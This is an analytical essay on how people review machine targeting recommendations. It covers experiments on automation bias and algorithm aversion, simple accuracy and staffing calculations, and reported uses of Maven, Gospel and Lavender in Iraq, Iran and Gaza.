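*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) varied whether the pilot or the automation controlled the weapons. Twelve pilots flew a single-seat simulator while doing three tasks at once. They steered along a path drawn in the sky, reset any of five lights and four gauges that left its normal range, and looked for cubes, spheres and pyramids on the ground, each of which required a different weapon. They always did the steering and monitoring manually.

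Only the targeting varied, and in manual runs the pilots did all of it. With partial automation, the computer found the target and selected the weapon, and the pilot checked both and released the weapon, which is a form of consent. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon while the pilot watched.

Steering was least accurate in the manual runs, more accurate when pilots kept control of the release, and most accurate when the computer fired. But pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster on average when they kept control of the release (3.28 seconds) than when the computer fired (3.81 seconds). Neither time differed significantly from manual performance.

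Surprisingly, the pilots were faster at a different task when they fired their own weapons. Hancock's explanation is that full automation turns a task into something to monitor, and people are bad at monitoring. But the pilots also had something extra to do in the fully automated run. Only before that run, Hancock told them that they would have to report how many targets the system had correctly destroyed, so that they wouldn't ignore the targeting display. Keeping this count while doing everything else may account for part of the half-second difference.

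Ceiling effects limit the rest of the results. They occur when a task is so easy that almost everyone scores near the maximum, which hides the advantage of a better arrangement. These pilots responded to practically every light and gauge, raised almost no false alarms and rarely missed a target, with about one appearing each minute. Hancock kept targets infrequent because they are rare in real flying, but as a result only steering error and reaction time could vary much.

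Targeting accuracy would be the most useful result, but it cannot be compared between partial and full automation. With partial automation, each release was a response by the pilot that Hancock could mark as right or wrong. With full automation, the pilots made no response, so any accuracy score would describe only the script the computer was following. That script included one failure, a wrong weapon for the last target of each automated run. The pilots' counts after the fully automated run contained only one mistake, so almost all of them had noticed the failure, but by then the computer had fired.

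Hancock had also expected full automation to feel more taxing, because the pilots would have responsibility without authority. The pilots did not rate it as more taxing, and their workload ratings did not differ between the manual and automated runs. He notes that the manual runs lasted four minutes and the automated runs six, which may have hidden a real difference between the two.

Hancock concludes that measured performance justifies leaving the final release with pilots, but the measurements support a weaker claim. When pilots kept the release, they steered less accurately but were half a second faster on the gauges, and both differences only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hancock accepts that there is no general way to weigh one against the other, and a pilot flying close to the ground might gladly give up the half-second. The planted failure supports his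 conclusion better, because a pilot who still holds the release can refuse to fire the wrong weapon, whereas one who is watching can only report it. But the experiment was not designed to measure how often pilots would refuse. It also tested only a dozen volunteers, whose flying experience ranged from under 100 to 5,500 hours, and only one had professional experience of aircraft with electronic flight controls.

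### Why a wrong recommendation costs more than wrong information

In both experiments the software supplied an answer and the person, at most, checked it. Software can also supply facts and leave the conclusion to the person. *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) compared the two approaches in a simulated air-defence task where people identified aircraft and engaged hostile ones. The software gave either information about an aircraft's status or a recommended identification, and it was sometimes wrong. Its mistakes harmed performance more when it gave recommendations.

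Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, repeated the comparison with something close to the officer's job. Participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units, identified the most dangerous enemy and chose a friendly unit to engage it. They had one of four kinds of help:

- a list of possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, in no order of merit
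- the pairings ranked from best to worst
- the best three pairings
- the single best pairing.

The help was right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

When the software was right, every kind of help made decisions more accurate. Recommendations improved accuracy more than information did, and the gain was larger the more the software narrowed the choice. Recommendations also significantly shortened decision times. When the software was wrong, all three kinds of recommendation sharply reduced accuracy, while wrong information had no comparable effect.

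The ranked-list result should worry the officer. The list included every option, so a participant could have found the right pairing further down, but the order alone was enough to mislead. The officer's screen also ranks its eight candidates. The ranking can influence her choice even though she can pick any line, so a designer is wrong to treat it as mere information.

An officer is more likely to catch an error when the software shows her the evidence than when it ranks the targets for her. Suppose her screen shows the video, the intercept near the warehouse with its date, which is two weeks out of date, and the distance from the truck to the nearest house. She has to combine these herself, and she may notice the date or see that the truck in the video has no antenna. If the screen instead puts the truck at the top of a list, the old intercept is already included in the score. To find the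 error, she would have to examine how the score was calculated, and she has little reason to do so because she already has an answer. She also has less reason to think of an option that the software didn't offer.

Leaving the conclusion to the person also has a drawback. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, a 2025 experiment, participants had to select an uncrewed vehicle using displays with varying amounts of extra information. The extra information made them faster, lowered their sense of workload and raised their trust, whether or not the software also gave a recommendation. It significantly improved their accuracy only when there was a recommendation, even though participants without one scrutinised the information more closely. This favours showing the evidence next to the score, and gives reason to doubt that more data alone will lead an officer to the right target.

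So there is a trade-off between routine performance and catching the machine's errors, and a short formula shows how it works. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the software is right, *a* the person's accuracy in those cases, and *b* the person's accuracy when the software is wrong. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

The following figures are invented, but they have the shape that Rovira and colleagues found.

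| Kind of help | Accuracy when software is right | Accuracy when software is wrong | Overall, software 60% right | Overall, software 80% right | Overall, software 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 95% | 40% | 73% | 84% | 92% |
| Information only | 85% | 75% | 81% | 83% | 84.5% |

With these figures, the recommendation gives more correct decisions once the software is right more than about 78 percent of the time. That calculation counts all mistakes equally, although an officer who follows a bad recommendation may shell a family's truck, while one who overlooks a good recommendation may only lose a chance to hit a launcher. If mistakes made on wrong advice count five times as much as the others, the software must be right about 95 percent of the time before the recommendation is the better choice. A designer cannot tell from overall accuracy alone whether the software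 meets this standard, because the threshold depends on *b*, which comes from cases too rare to appear in most short trials.

The formula also makes recommendations look better than they are, because it treats *b* as fixed. Rovira and colleagues found that wrong recommendations did more harm when the software was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time. People check less as failures become rarer, so they get worse at catching wrong recommendations, the one task the arrangement needs them for. Human-factors researchers compare this to felling trees, where the tallest fall hardest. More reliable software can still reduce the total number of wrong decisions, but by less than its improved reliability suggests.

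Both experiments used simulations and predate modern image recognition. Their age matters less than it would for a claim about what machines can do, because the finding concerns how people treat an answer they are given. Neither experiment tested a recommendation that comes with a fluent written explanation, which a language model can now provide. Such an explanation might expose the stale intercept or make it more convincing.

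Another option is for an officer to commit to a target before she sees the software's recommendation, and then keep or change her answer, as participants did in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft identification study. She would then have her own judgement to compare with the software's, but this would use up most of the time that the software was meant to save.

### Target recognition that switches on when the operator falls behind

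All these arrangements fix the machine's share of the work in advance. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes an experiment in which that share could change during the mission. Sixteen participants, aged 18 to 28, supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot for five minutes at a time. They had to identify 20 targets seen by the drone, with six seconds for each, and deal with the robot each time it stopped. They also had to answer radio calls and notice when a unit's icon moved on the map.

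People are poor at noticing such movements when they are busy. In a preliminary experiment without automation, participants caught 35 percent of the moves that happened while they were working on the drone's targets and 13 percent of those that coincided with a flashing signal from the robot. The researchers used this weakness to decide when to automate. Halfway through a mission, the software checked how many of the first four moves the participant had noticed. If it was fewer than half, automatic target recognition took over identifying targets for the rest of the mission.

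The experiment compared this adaptive arrangement with manual work and with a fixed arrangement, in which target recognition switched on halfway through the mission for everyone. In the second half, participants noticed 22.6 percent of the moves when working manually, 42.9 percent with the fixed arrangement and 57.8 percent with the adaptive one. They rated their workload at 42.5, 32.5 and 23.8 out of 100, respectively. They also answered more questions about the situation correctly with automation than without it, but the adaptive arrangement was not significantly better than the fixed one on that measure.

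The benefit of automation over manual work is easy to believe, since the software removed a demanding task. The extra benefit of adapting to the individual is much harder to explain. When the radio task was difficult, every participant fell below the threshold, so all of them got help. When it was easy, three participants did not get help in the first round and one did not in the second, a total of four missions out of 64. In the other 60, people in the adaptive arrangement received the same software at the same moment as people in the fixed one, yet did considerably better. Parasuraman and colleagues credit the fit between the help and the person's needs, but comparing two nearly identical arrangements cannot establish this, and something else may have differed between them.

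The experiment also does not show whether participants would have caught a false identification after the software took over, which is the most important question for targeting. It analysed how well they identified targets only before that point. By design, the software helped only operators who had already lost track of the map, and they may be the least able to notice a mistake.

An adaptive system would take over part of the officer's work when she was most overloaded, and would itself trigger the change. She could still make the final decision on whether to fire, because the system would take over only identification. But the threshold for the change would be another setting that someone else had chosen for her, and frequent use might weaken her own skill at identifying targets. A force could reduce these problems by letting her accept or refuse the help, which the participants could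 not do.

### Agents that choose for themselves

A person and a machine can also select targets side by side, with neither approving the other's choices. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a herding video game. The player and a computer-controlled partner chase spherical cows into a circle in the middle of a field. The cows run from any herder who comes within ten metres, so each herder has to choose a cow, get behind it and drive it in.

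All three versions of the partner moved by the same equations and differed only in how they chose their next cow. The first used a rule the researchers had derived from watching people. Under this rule, a herder picks the cow at the smallest angle from itself, as seen from the centre of the field, favours cows far from the other player, and collects a nearer cow on the way if two are roughly in line. In about 79 percent of trials in an earlier study, the basic rule correctly predicted the order in which solo players took three cows. The second version learned by reinforcement, trying out choices and receiving rewards for getting cows into the circle, and trained with copies of itself. The third learned in the same way but trained with the rule-based version, which stood in for a human partner.

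Sixty-two students, with an average age of 19, each played with one of the three agents. The researchers measured how closely the choices and paths of both players resembled those of pairs of people playing the same game. The rule-based agent was the most human-like, and the agent trained with copies of itself was the least. The gap was widest, at 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, with five cows on the field.

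The students' choices hardly depended on their partner. There was no difference with three or four cows. With five, students who played with the agent trained with a human stand-in chose less like people in human pairs than students who played with the rule-based agent did. The researchers speculate that these students may have thought their partner highly capable and let it choose. If that is right, the finding is important, because the students would have given up part of their role in selecting targets when nothing in the game required them to.

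Resemblance to human pairs measures how predictable a partner is, and a predictable partner helps someone who has to decide which target to leave alone. The comparison does not measure success, since it does not show which teams finished soonest, and a partner that chose better than people do would have scored badly. Bin Kamruddin and colleagues expect learned agents to be more practical in complicated settings, where researchers cannot easily write down the rule that people follow.

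The students also lacked the authority a commander would need over their partner. They could not approve or reject its choice of cow, or order it to stop. All the agents took the player's position into account, so a student who wanted a particular cow left alone could only move and hope the agent responded.

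## When people follow the machine and when they overrule it

An officer who approves every recommendation is exactly as accurate as her software, however carefully she reads each one. To be more accurate than the software, she has to overrule it, and mostly when it is wrong. She can fail in two ways. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. Which failure does more harm depends on how accurate the person and the machine are to begin with.

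### When a human decision adds accuracy

Suppose the officer has to say of each of 100 vehicles whether it is a rocket launcher. Without help she would be right about 70 of them, and the software is right about 90. Their errors are independent, which means that the software is no more likely to be wrong about the vehicles that fool her than about any others. Multiplying the accuracies gives four combinations:

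| Officer's first answer | Software's answer | Vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63 | They agree on the right answer |
| Wrong | Right | 27 | They disagree, and she should switch |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | They disagree, and she should not switch |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | They agree on the wrong answer |

With only two possible answers, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so she and the software disagree about 34 vehicles. Assume that she keeps her answer whenever the software agrees with it. Let *s* be the share of the 27 cases in which she switches to the software's correct answer, and *k* the share of the seven in which she keeps her own. Her final accuracy is

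$$A = 0.63 + 0.27\,s + 0.07\,k$$

The software alone scores 0.63 + 0.27 = 0.90. If she accepts 90 percent of the correct advice that contradicts her, she loses 2.7 right answers per 100 cases. To outscore the software, she must gain more than that by rejecting wrong advice, and she can do so in only seven cases. She must therefore reject at least 39 percent of the wrong advice that contradicts her (2.7 / 7 = 0.386).

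If she accepts less than about 74 percent of the correct advice, she cannot beat the software, because she loses more than seven right answers and can gain at most seven by rejecting wrong advice. She also cannot beat it if she switches to its answer equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. She would then score between 70 and 90 percent, reaching 90 only by switching every time. If she could always tell right advice from wrong, she would score 97 percent.

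Assuming that the officer's errors and the software's are independent is generous, since a camouflage net may fool both. Suppose she is right about only three of the ten vehicles that the software gets wrong, and that overall accuracy stays the same for both. If she still accepts 90 percent of the correct advice that contradicts her, she now has to reject 77 percent of the wrong advice. Checking information the software never had, for example by calling a patrol near the warehouse, is therefore more useful than watching the same video again.

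In practice, people tend not to adopt correct advice that contradicts them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on topics from skin cancer to faked videos. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34 percent of cases where it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own correct answer in 80 percent of cases where it wrongly contradicted them. An officer with those habits would score 78 percent in the example above, which is better than the 70 percent she would score alone but worse than if she approved everything.

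*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. People may still like the arrangement. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), participants were 7 percentage points more likely to choose an algorithm's recommendation if they could adjust it, and they felt more confident in the result, but accuracy fell.

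These comparisons measure only whether an answer was right. An officer also judges things a label leaves out, such as who lives beside the warehouse, and a commander might accept a few more wrong labels to keep that judgment. But a force that justifies human approval as a way to make identification more accurate needs to measure *s* and *k* for its own officers and software.

### A robot that disagreed at random

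In an experiment on decisions to kill, people erred in the other direction. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 students take part in a simulated drone mission to 12 destinations with a robot partner. At each destination, the students saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried. To make the students take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike.

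After each student answered and rated their confidence, the robot agreed or disagreed, and the student could change the answer before deciding whether to fire. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it could not process the images at all. It disagreed in half of the trials, regardless of the right answer.

Students reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases when the robot disagreed and 1.2 percent when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of all trials, but their final answers after a disagreement were right in only 53.8 percent, little better than chance. Their decision to fire or hold fire also contradicted their first identification in 61.9 percent of the disagreements.

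Holbrook and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 423 American adults, whose average age was 42. This time participants reversed 67.3 percent of their identifications when the agent disagreed. Accuracy was 65.0 percent for first answers and 41.3 percent after a disagreement.

Both falls in accuracy are approximate, because the starting figures include trials in which the robot agreed with the participant. If 65.0 percent of first answers had been right and participants had reversed 67.3 percent of their answers at random, 44.8 percent would have been right afterwards. The reported figure is lower, even though participants were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones, which should have raised it. Their first answers were therefore probably more accurate in the disagreement trials than on average, which would mean the real fall was larger.

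The second experiment also tested whether a humanlike partner caused the reversals. Participants reversed 67.9 percent of their answers with an animated humanoid, 68.9 percent with a talking machine that had no human shape, and 65.1 percent when the same machine gave its verdicts in a text box. Removing the face and voice could therefore leave nearly all of the problem in place, including for the officer, whose software already looks like the text box.

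People were more likely to defer to the robot when they were unsure. In the first experiment, students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out 66 percent confident on average, while those who reversed had started at 49 percent. The robot's agreement raised confidence by about 16 points, although it carried no more information than its disagreement did. An officer whose confidence rises in the same way when her software agrees with her has less reason to look again, and so less chance of finding the three vehicles in 100 that both of them got wrong.

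More encouragingly, participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Holbrook and colleagues therefore suggest that bad advice to harm people may be less persuasive than bad advice to spare them. This matters for software that nominates targets, because its errors make an attack more likely. But participants' reluctance in a game is weak evidence of how officers whose job is to find targets would behave.

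The word "overtrust" also needs care. A robot that really was right 90 percent of the time would disagree with a typical student in about four of 12 trials, so six disagreements gave little warning. Nobody told the participants whether their earlier answers had been correct, and the evidence was no longer on the screen. In the second experiment, they rated the agent's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If they believed the agent was more able, it was sensible to defer to it. Their mistake was to believe this of an adviser whose record they had never seen. An officer posted to a headquarters with unfamiliar software could easily make the same mistake.

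### Cadets who could check the picture

In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, participants could check the recommendation against what they saw. They first decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's by comparing the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail with a guide. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs. The team tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had some university education and had taken part in a 2022 survey in nine countries.

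The main results come from the easier rounds, where a careful participant could verify the answer.

| | Cadets | Civilians | Rounds included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice |
| The same, adjusted for differences between participants | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only those in which the AI was wrong |
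| "Algorithm aversion" | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice |

The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones mainly because they exclude the rounds with correct advice, which were roughly half of the total. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

The figures for aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they seem to have filtered nothing out. Each person played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so before any filtering there would be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians. The reported totals are close to these, at 516 and 1,592.

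The filter matters because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that matched what they already thought. Without the filter, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, so 229 "aversions" would mean, implausibly, that the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations.

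In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time. If that held in the experiment, about 200 of the 229 cases were cadets keeping a correct answer that the AI had confirmed, which would leave about 30 real rejections out of about 60 chances. This estimate is rough because practice had no time limit, but it shows that the published figure could be far off. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than bias and equally common in both groups, but the cases need to be recounted to check both conclusions.

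Aversion to a machine's advice can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

Counting only the people who started out right would probably strengthen the finding on bias, because with two possible answers, only they can switch to a wrong one. Cadets did better than civilians in practice, 77 percent against 52, so they probably had more chances to be misled.

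Kahn and colleagues suggest that the military participants were misled less often because of their training and education in AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The adjusted comparison allowed for practice scores, age, sex, beliefs about AI and knowledge of it, and none of these predicted who would follow wrong advice. Effort might also have played a part. A score of 52 percent on a question with two answers is about what guessing would produce, so some of the civilians may not have understood the task or tried very hard.

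Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told that it was still being tested, while the description made hardly any difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the adviser described as tested was wrong as often as the other, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting it more. Trusting a system more because it is described as tested is useful only if the military's claims about testing are true.

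Besides military training, a likely reason the cadets differed from Holbrook's students is that the cadets could look at the aircraft again. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which the chance to verify a claim independently predicted people's reliance on AI better than whether the claim came with an explanation. The officer can look for an antenna on the truck in the video, but she can't check from her desk whether the radio intercept really came from a launcher crew, so she is likely to trust the score there.

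### What knowledge of AI changes

The civilians in that comparison came from a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between.

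The results have roughly that shape. After adjusting for other differences, the chance that a participant switched after AI advice was 22 percent at the lowest level of knowledge, peaked at 25 percent and fell to 16 percent at the highest. Familiarity, measured by how much people had heard or read about AI, had a larger effect, with the chance of switching rising from 19 percent at the lowest level to a peak of 29 percent, then falling to 22 percent at the highest. People who had done well in practice switched less, and harder rounds made everyone switch more.

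The upper end of the knowledge curve is based on very few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. A more basic problem is that Horowitz and Kahn measured switching, which is an error when the advice is wrong and an improvement when it is right. Experts who switch less may be catching the AI's mistakes or ignoring good advice, so the study doesn't show that teaching officers about AI would make their decisions more accurate.

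The study gives a reason to worry about short courses. If trust rises faster than understanding, an officer who has had a one-day introduction could be more easily swayed by the machine than one who has had no training. But this is a guess, because the study compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone through training.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Holbrook's students and the West Point cadets all answered before they saw the machine's advice. In most public offices that use decision software, people see the advice first. Prison officials in Catalonia see a computed risk that an inmate will reoffend, then confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that the officials disagree with the rating 3.2 percent of the time. Yet only about two in ten of the inmates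 rated high-risk go on to reoffend. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers all ratings and the second only high ones, but officials do not seem to scrutinize the ratings closely.

Agudo and colleagues copied the procedure in two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. A fictitious AI gave an assessment that matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants saw the assessment before judging, and the rest saw it afterwards. The wrong assessment harmed judgements more among those who saw it before judging.

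Part of that benefit is built into the design, since advice cannot influence a judgement that a person has already given. The officer can still change her mind afterwards. Holbrook's participants entered an identification and a confidence rating before the robot gave its answer, then reversed most of the identifications that differed from the robot's. Recording her own judgement first does not make an officer defend it when she is unsure.

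Berger and colleagues take the idea further by having a person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's response. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. This was more accurate than giving a person the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the AI was right in a dispute, the second person sided with it 71 percent of the time, compared with the 34 percent of people who accepted correct AI advice that contradicted their own answer.

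The procedure has a serious drawback for targeting. When the AI was wrong, the final answer was right about 12 percentage points less often than under ordinary advice, because the second person rejected the AI's error in only 47 percent of disputes. The procedure still improved accuracy overall because it used more of the AI's correct answers, and the AI was right 77 percent of the time. A force that considers shelling a family's truck worse than missing a launcher might reasonably reject the procedure. It could instead require both people to agree before an attack, though it would then miss more launchers.

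This approach also requires considerable extra staff time, since between 22 and 49 percent of cases needed a second person. In the example of the 100 vehicles, a second officer of equal skill would bring the score to 87 percent, still below the software alone. Berger and colleagues calculated their results by recombining decisions that people had already made. Those people did not know that they were settling a dispute, and an officer who did know might behave differently.

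### Accuracy figures, explanations and context

Another approach is to keep the advice but tell the person more about it, most simply how accurate the software is. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, with 94 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same face. The software was right about 93 percent of the time throughout, but participants were told that it was 95 percent accurate, that it was 70 percent accurate, or nothing about its accuracy.

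The stated figure made no significant difference to how well people handled either right or wrong advice. They did better overall with advice than without it, but when the software was wrong they did worse than they would have done unaided. As a group they never beat the software, although between 30 and 40 of the 94 did so individually in each condition. An officer can also use an average for the whole system only to estimate how often the software will be wrong, not to judge whether it is wrong about this truck.

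In a later experiment with 75 people, Kokje and colleagues showed, for each pair of faces, how similar the software had found them, as a percentage. Performance rose by about one point, but the score helped only on pairs the software had classified correctly. One difficulty is that people could misread the score. The software declared a match at 60 percent similarity or more, so 62 percent meant a close call, but someone who did not know the cut-off could take it for moderate confidence. The software also misclassified only 14 pairs in the first experiment and 12 in the later one, so a small benefit on those pairs could have gone undetected.

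Explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the photographs alone and the specifications alone had suggested. By design, the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two suggestions matched. Participants followed the advice more often when they saw a match, whether the advice was right or wrong, but ignored conflicts. Written explanations raised accuracy because they persuaded people to accept more of the advice, which was mostly right, but they did not help people spot the errors.

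Mishra and colleagues designed their task so that agreement was uninformative, whereas the officer should usually feel surer when the video and the intercept both point to a launcher. She could still be too confident if the two are not independent, for instance if the analyst who labelled the video had already read the intercept.

Experience with drones may not keep an operator from accepting the machine's mistakes. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed recorded search missions to seven drone pilots, developers and researchers. In one mission, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it, and the display explained what the drone was doing. Five of the seven believed a person was there. The display included video so that viewers could check, but many of the less experienced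 participants who watched that clip complained that they couldn't make out objects in the picture.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment cannot support that because it had no group without explanations. They have better evidence about the length of explanations. When two events happened at once, 64 percent of the less experienced participants understood both with a brief explanation, compared with 48 percent with a detailed one. Reading an explanation takes time that the officer could otherwise spend watching the target.

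Other studies have found that explanations help or have no effect. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies and found contradictory results even among systems with similar levels of automation. They blame vague task descriptions and too little testing with intended users. That is a good reason to test a result about car prices in a headquarters before applying it there.

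The content of an explanation may matter more than whether the officer gets one. Most explanations give reasons why the advice is right. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014) instead showed people the conditions that could make it wrong. Seventeen participants sent surveillance aircraft to new tasks at short notice. They worked by hand, with recommendations that were right 80 percent of the time, or with the same recommendations and the current state of the factors that affected the recommendations' reliability.

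Correct recommendations improved the aircraft's coverage and wrong ones reduced it, but participants given the added context avoided some of that loss. The experiment was small and the context helped only partly, but it was meant to improve the ability that the calculation requires, which is telling good advice from bad in the case at hand. For the officer, the equivalent would be a note beside the score that the intercept is two weeks old and that the software has little data on trucks under snow. To write that note, the designers have to find out what makes their software fail before she needs the warning.

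## How volume and time limits affect human review

A note that an intercept is two weeks old helps only if the reviewing officer has time to read it and call somebody about it. How much time she has depends on how many recommendations arrive, how long each takes to check and how many people share the work. Faster software increases the number of recommendations but doesn't add reviewers.

### Review as a queue

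Engineers would describe her headquarters as a queue. Recommendations arrive at some rate, and each occupies a reviewer for some time. If *λ* is the number arriving per hour and *t* is the time in hours that each review takes, the number of reviewers who must be working at any moment is at least

$$c = \lambda\,t$$

If 1,000 targets arrive for review in 24 hours, one arrives about every 86 seconds. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, almost 21 more targets arrive during each review, so the team needs 21 reviewers working at all times. With eight-hour shifts, that means 63 people, not counting cover for breaks and illness. The 30-minute figure is only an illustration, but the same calculation works for any review time.

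Twenty-one reviewers are enough only if targets arrive evenly. Together they review 42 targets an hour. If half of the 1,000 targets arrive in the first six hours, the team reviews 252 in that time and 248 are left waiting. The next target to arrive would wait almost six hours for review, and by then the truck beside the warehouse would probably be gone.

Now suppose that the headquarters has only ten reviewers on duty. They have 240 working hours between them in a day, which is enough for 480 half-hour reviews. There are four ways to deal with the rest:

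| Response | What it means for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|
| Add staff | 11 more reviewers on duty at all times |
| Delay | 520 targets still waiting after 24 hours, which take another 26 hours |
| Drop cases | 520 targets that nobody reviews or attacks |
| Review each one less | 14.4 minutes for each target instead of 30 |

A commander will notice if review requires more people, takes more time or covers fewer targets. Shorter reviews are much harder to notice, because the log shows a decision and a name for every case whether the reviewer spent 14 minutes or 14 seconds, unless somebody records the time. Reviews at a busy headquarters can therefore become shorter without anyone deciding that they should.

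Reviewers could also divide their time unevenly, spending an hour on each of the 200 hardest cases and three minutes on each of the other 800. This is sensible if they can tell which cases are hard before reviewing them. If they sort by the software's score, a target that the software has misidentified with high confidence will receive only three minutes.

The slowest stage limits the whole process. Twenty-one analysts splitting the targets among themselves can study each one for half an hour, but if a single lawyer has to review them all, that lawyer has 86 seconds for each. Ten minutes of legal advice per target would require seven lawyers on duty around the clock.

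### The first day of the campaign in Iran

Marijan notes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign in Iran. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each one. A strike comes near the end of the targeting cycle, and staffs may have vetted many of these targets long before the war. If they had spread the work over 90 days, one person could have reviewed about 11 targets a day and given each half an hour. Marijan doesn't report when the targets were vetted, so the review could have been careful, hasty or a mixture.

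The information used in early vetting can be out of date by the time of the attack. Marijan writes that later reporting on the strike on a girls' school in southern Iran suggested that the likely cause was outdated intelligence rather than AI itself. A force can guard against this by checking each target again shortly before the attack. Spending five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would require four people on duty at all times, compared with 21 for a full review. But five minutes is enough only if recent images are already available and someone is free to look at them.

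Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He also said that AI tools can reduce work that used to take hours or even days to seconds. Both statements can be true, because the tools shorten the preparation and a person still has to review their recommendations. If preparation drops from days to seconds, human review becomes the slowest stage, and any pressure to go faster falls on the reviewers.

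Marijan worries that human judgement becomes procedural when recommendations come faster than people can question them. This is a plausible argument about working conditions, but nobody has published review times from Iran that would test it.

A smaller number of targets does not guarantee a sound review. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, Central Command's chief technology officer said that American forces had relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that people had double-checked its recommendations. Marijan describes a later investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq that year. The investigation identified him as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. This does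 not show that the software made the mistake or that a longer review would have saved him.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed claims about rushed approvals come from Gaza. Israel's army created a Target Administration Division in 2019 to produce more targets, faster. In the May 2021 fighting, the army used a system called Gospel to generate recommendations, which intelligence staff turned into targets for the air force. In December 2022 Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, said that the army now identified as many targets in a month as it once had in a year.

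During the war that began in October 2023, Gospel reportedly marked buildings and other structures as possible targets, while a second system, Lavender, marked people. Most of the public detail comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, which interviewed Israeli intelligence personnel. Nadibaidze and colleagues compare these accounts with the Israeli army's own, which conflicts with them on how much humans checked the targets.

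The army says Gospel extracts intelligence quickly and automatically and recommends targets to researchers, which operational and legal teams then examine. The journalists' sources described staff working through lists with a checklist. One said there was "no time to delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Other personnel looked at the targets again before an attack but reportedly did not need to spend long on them.

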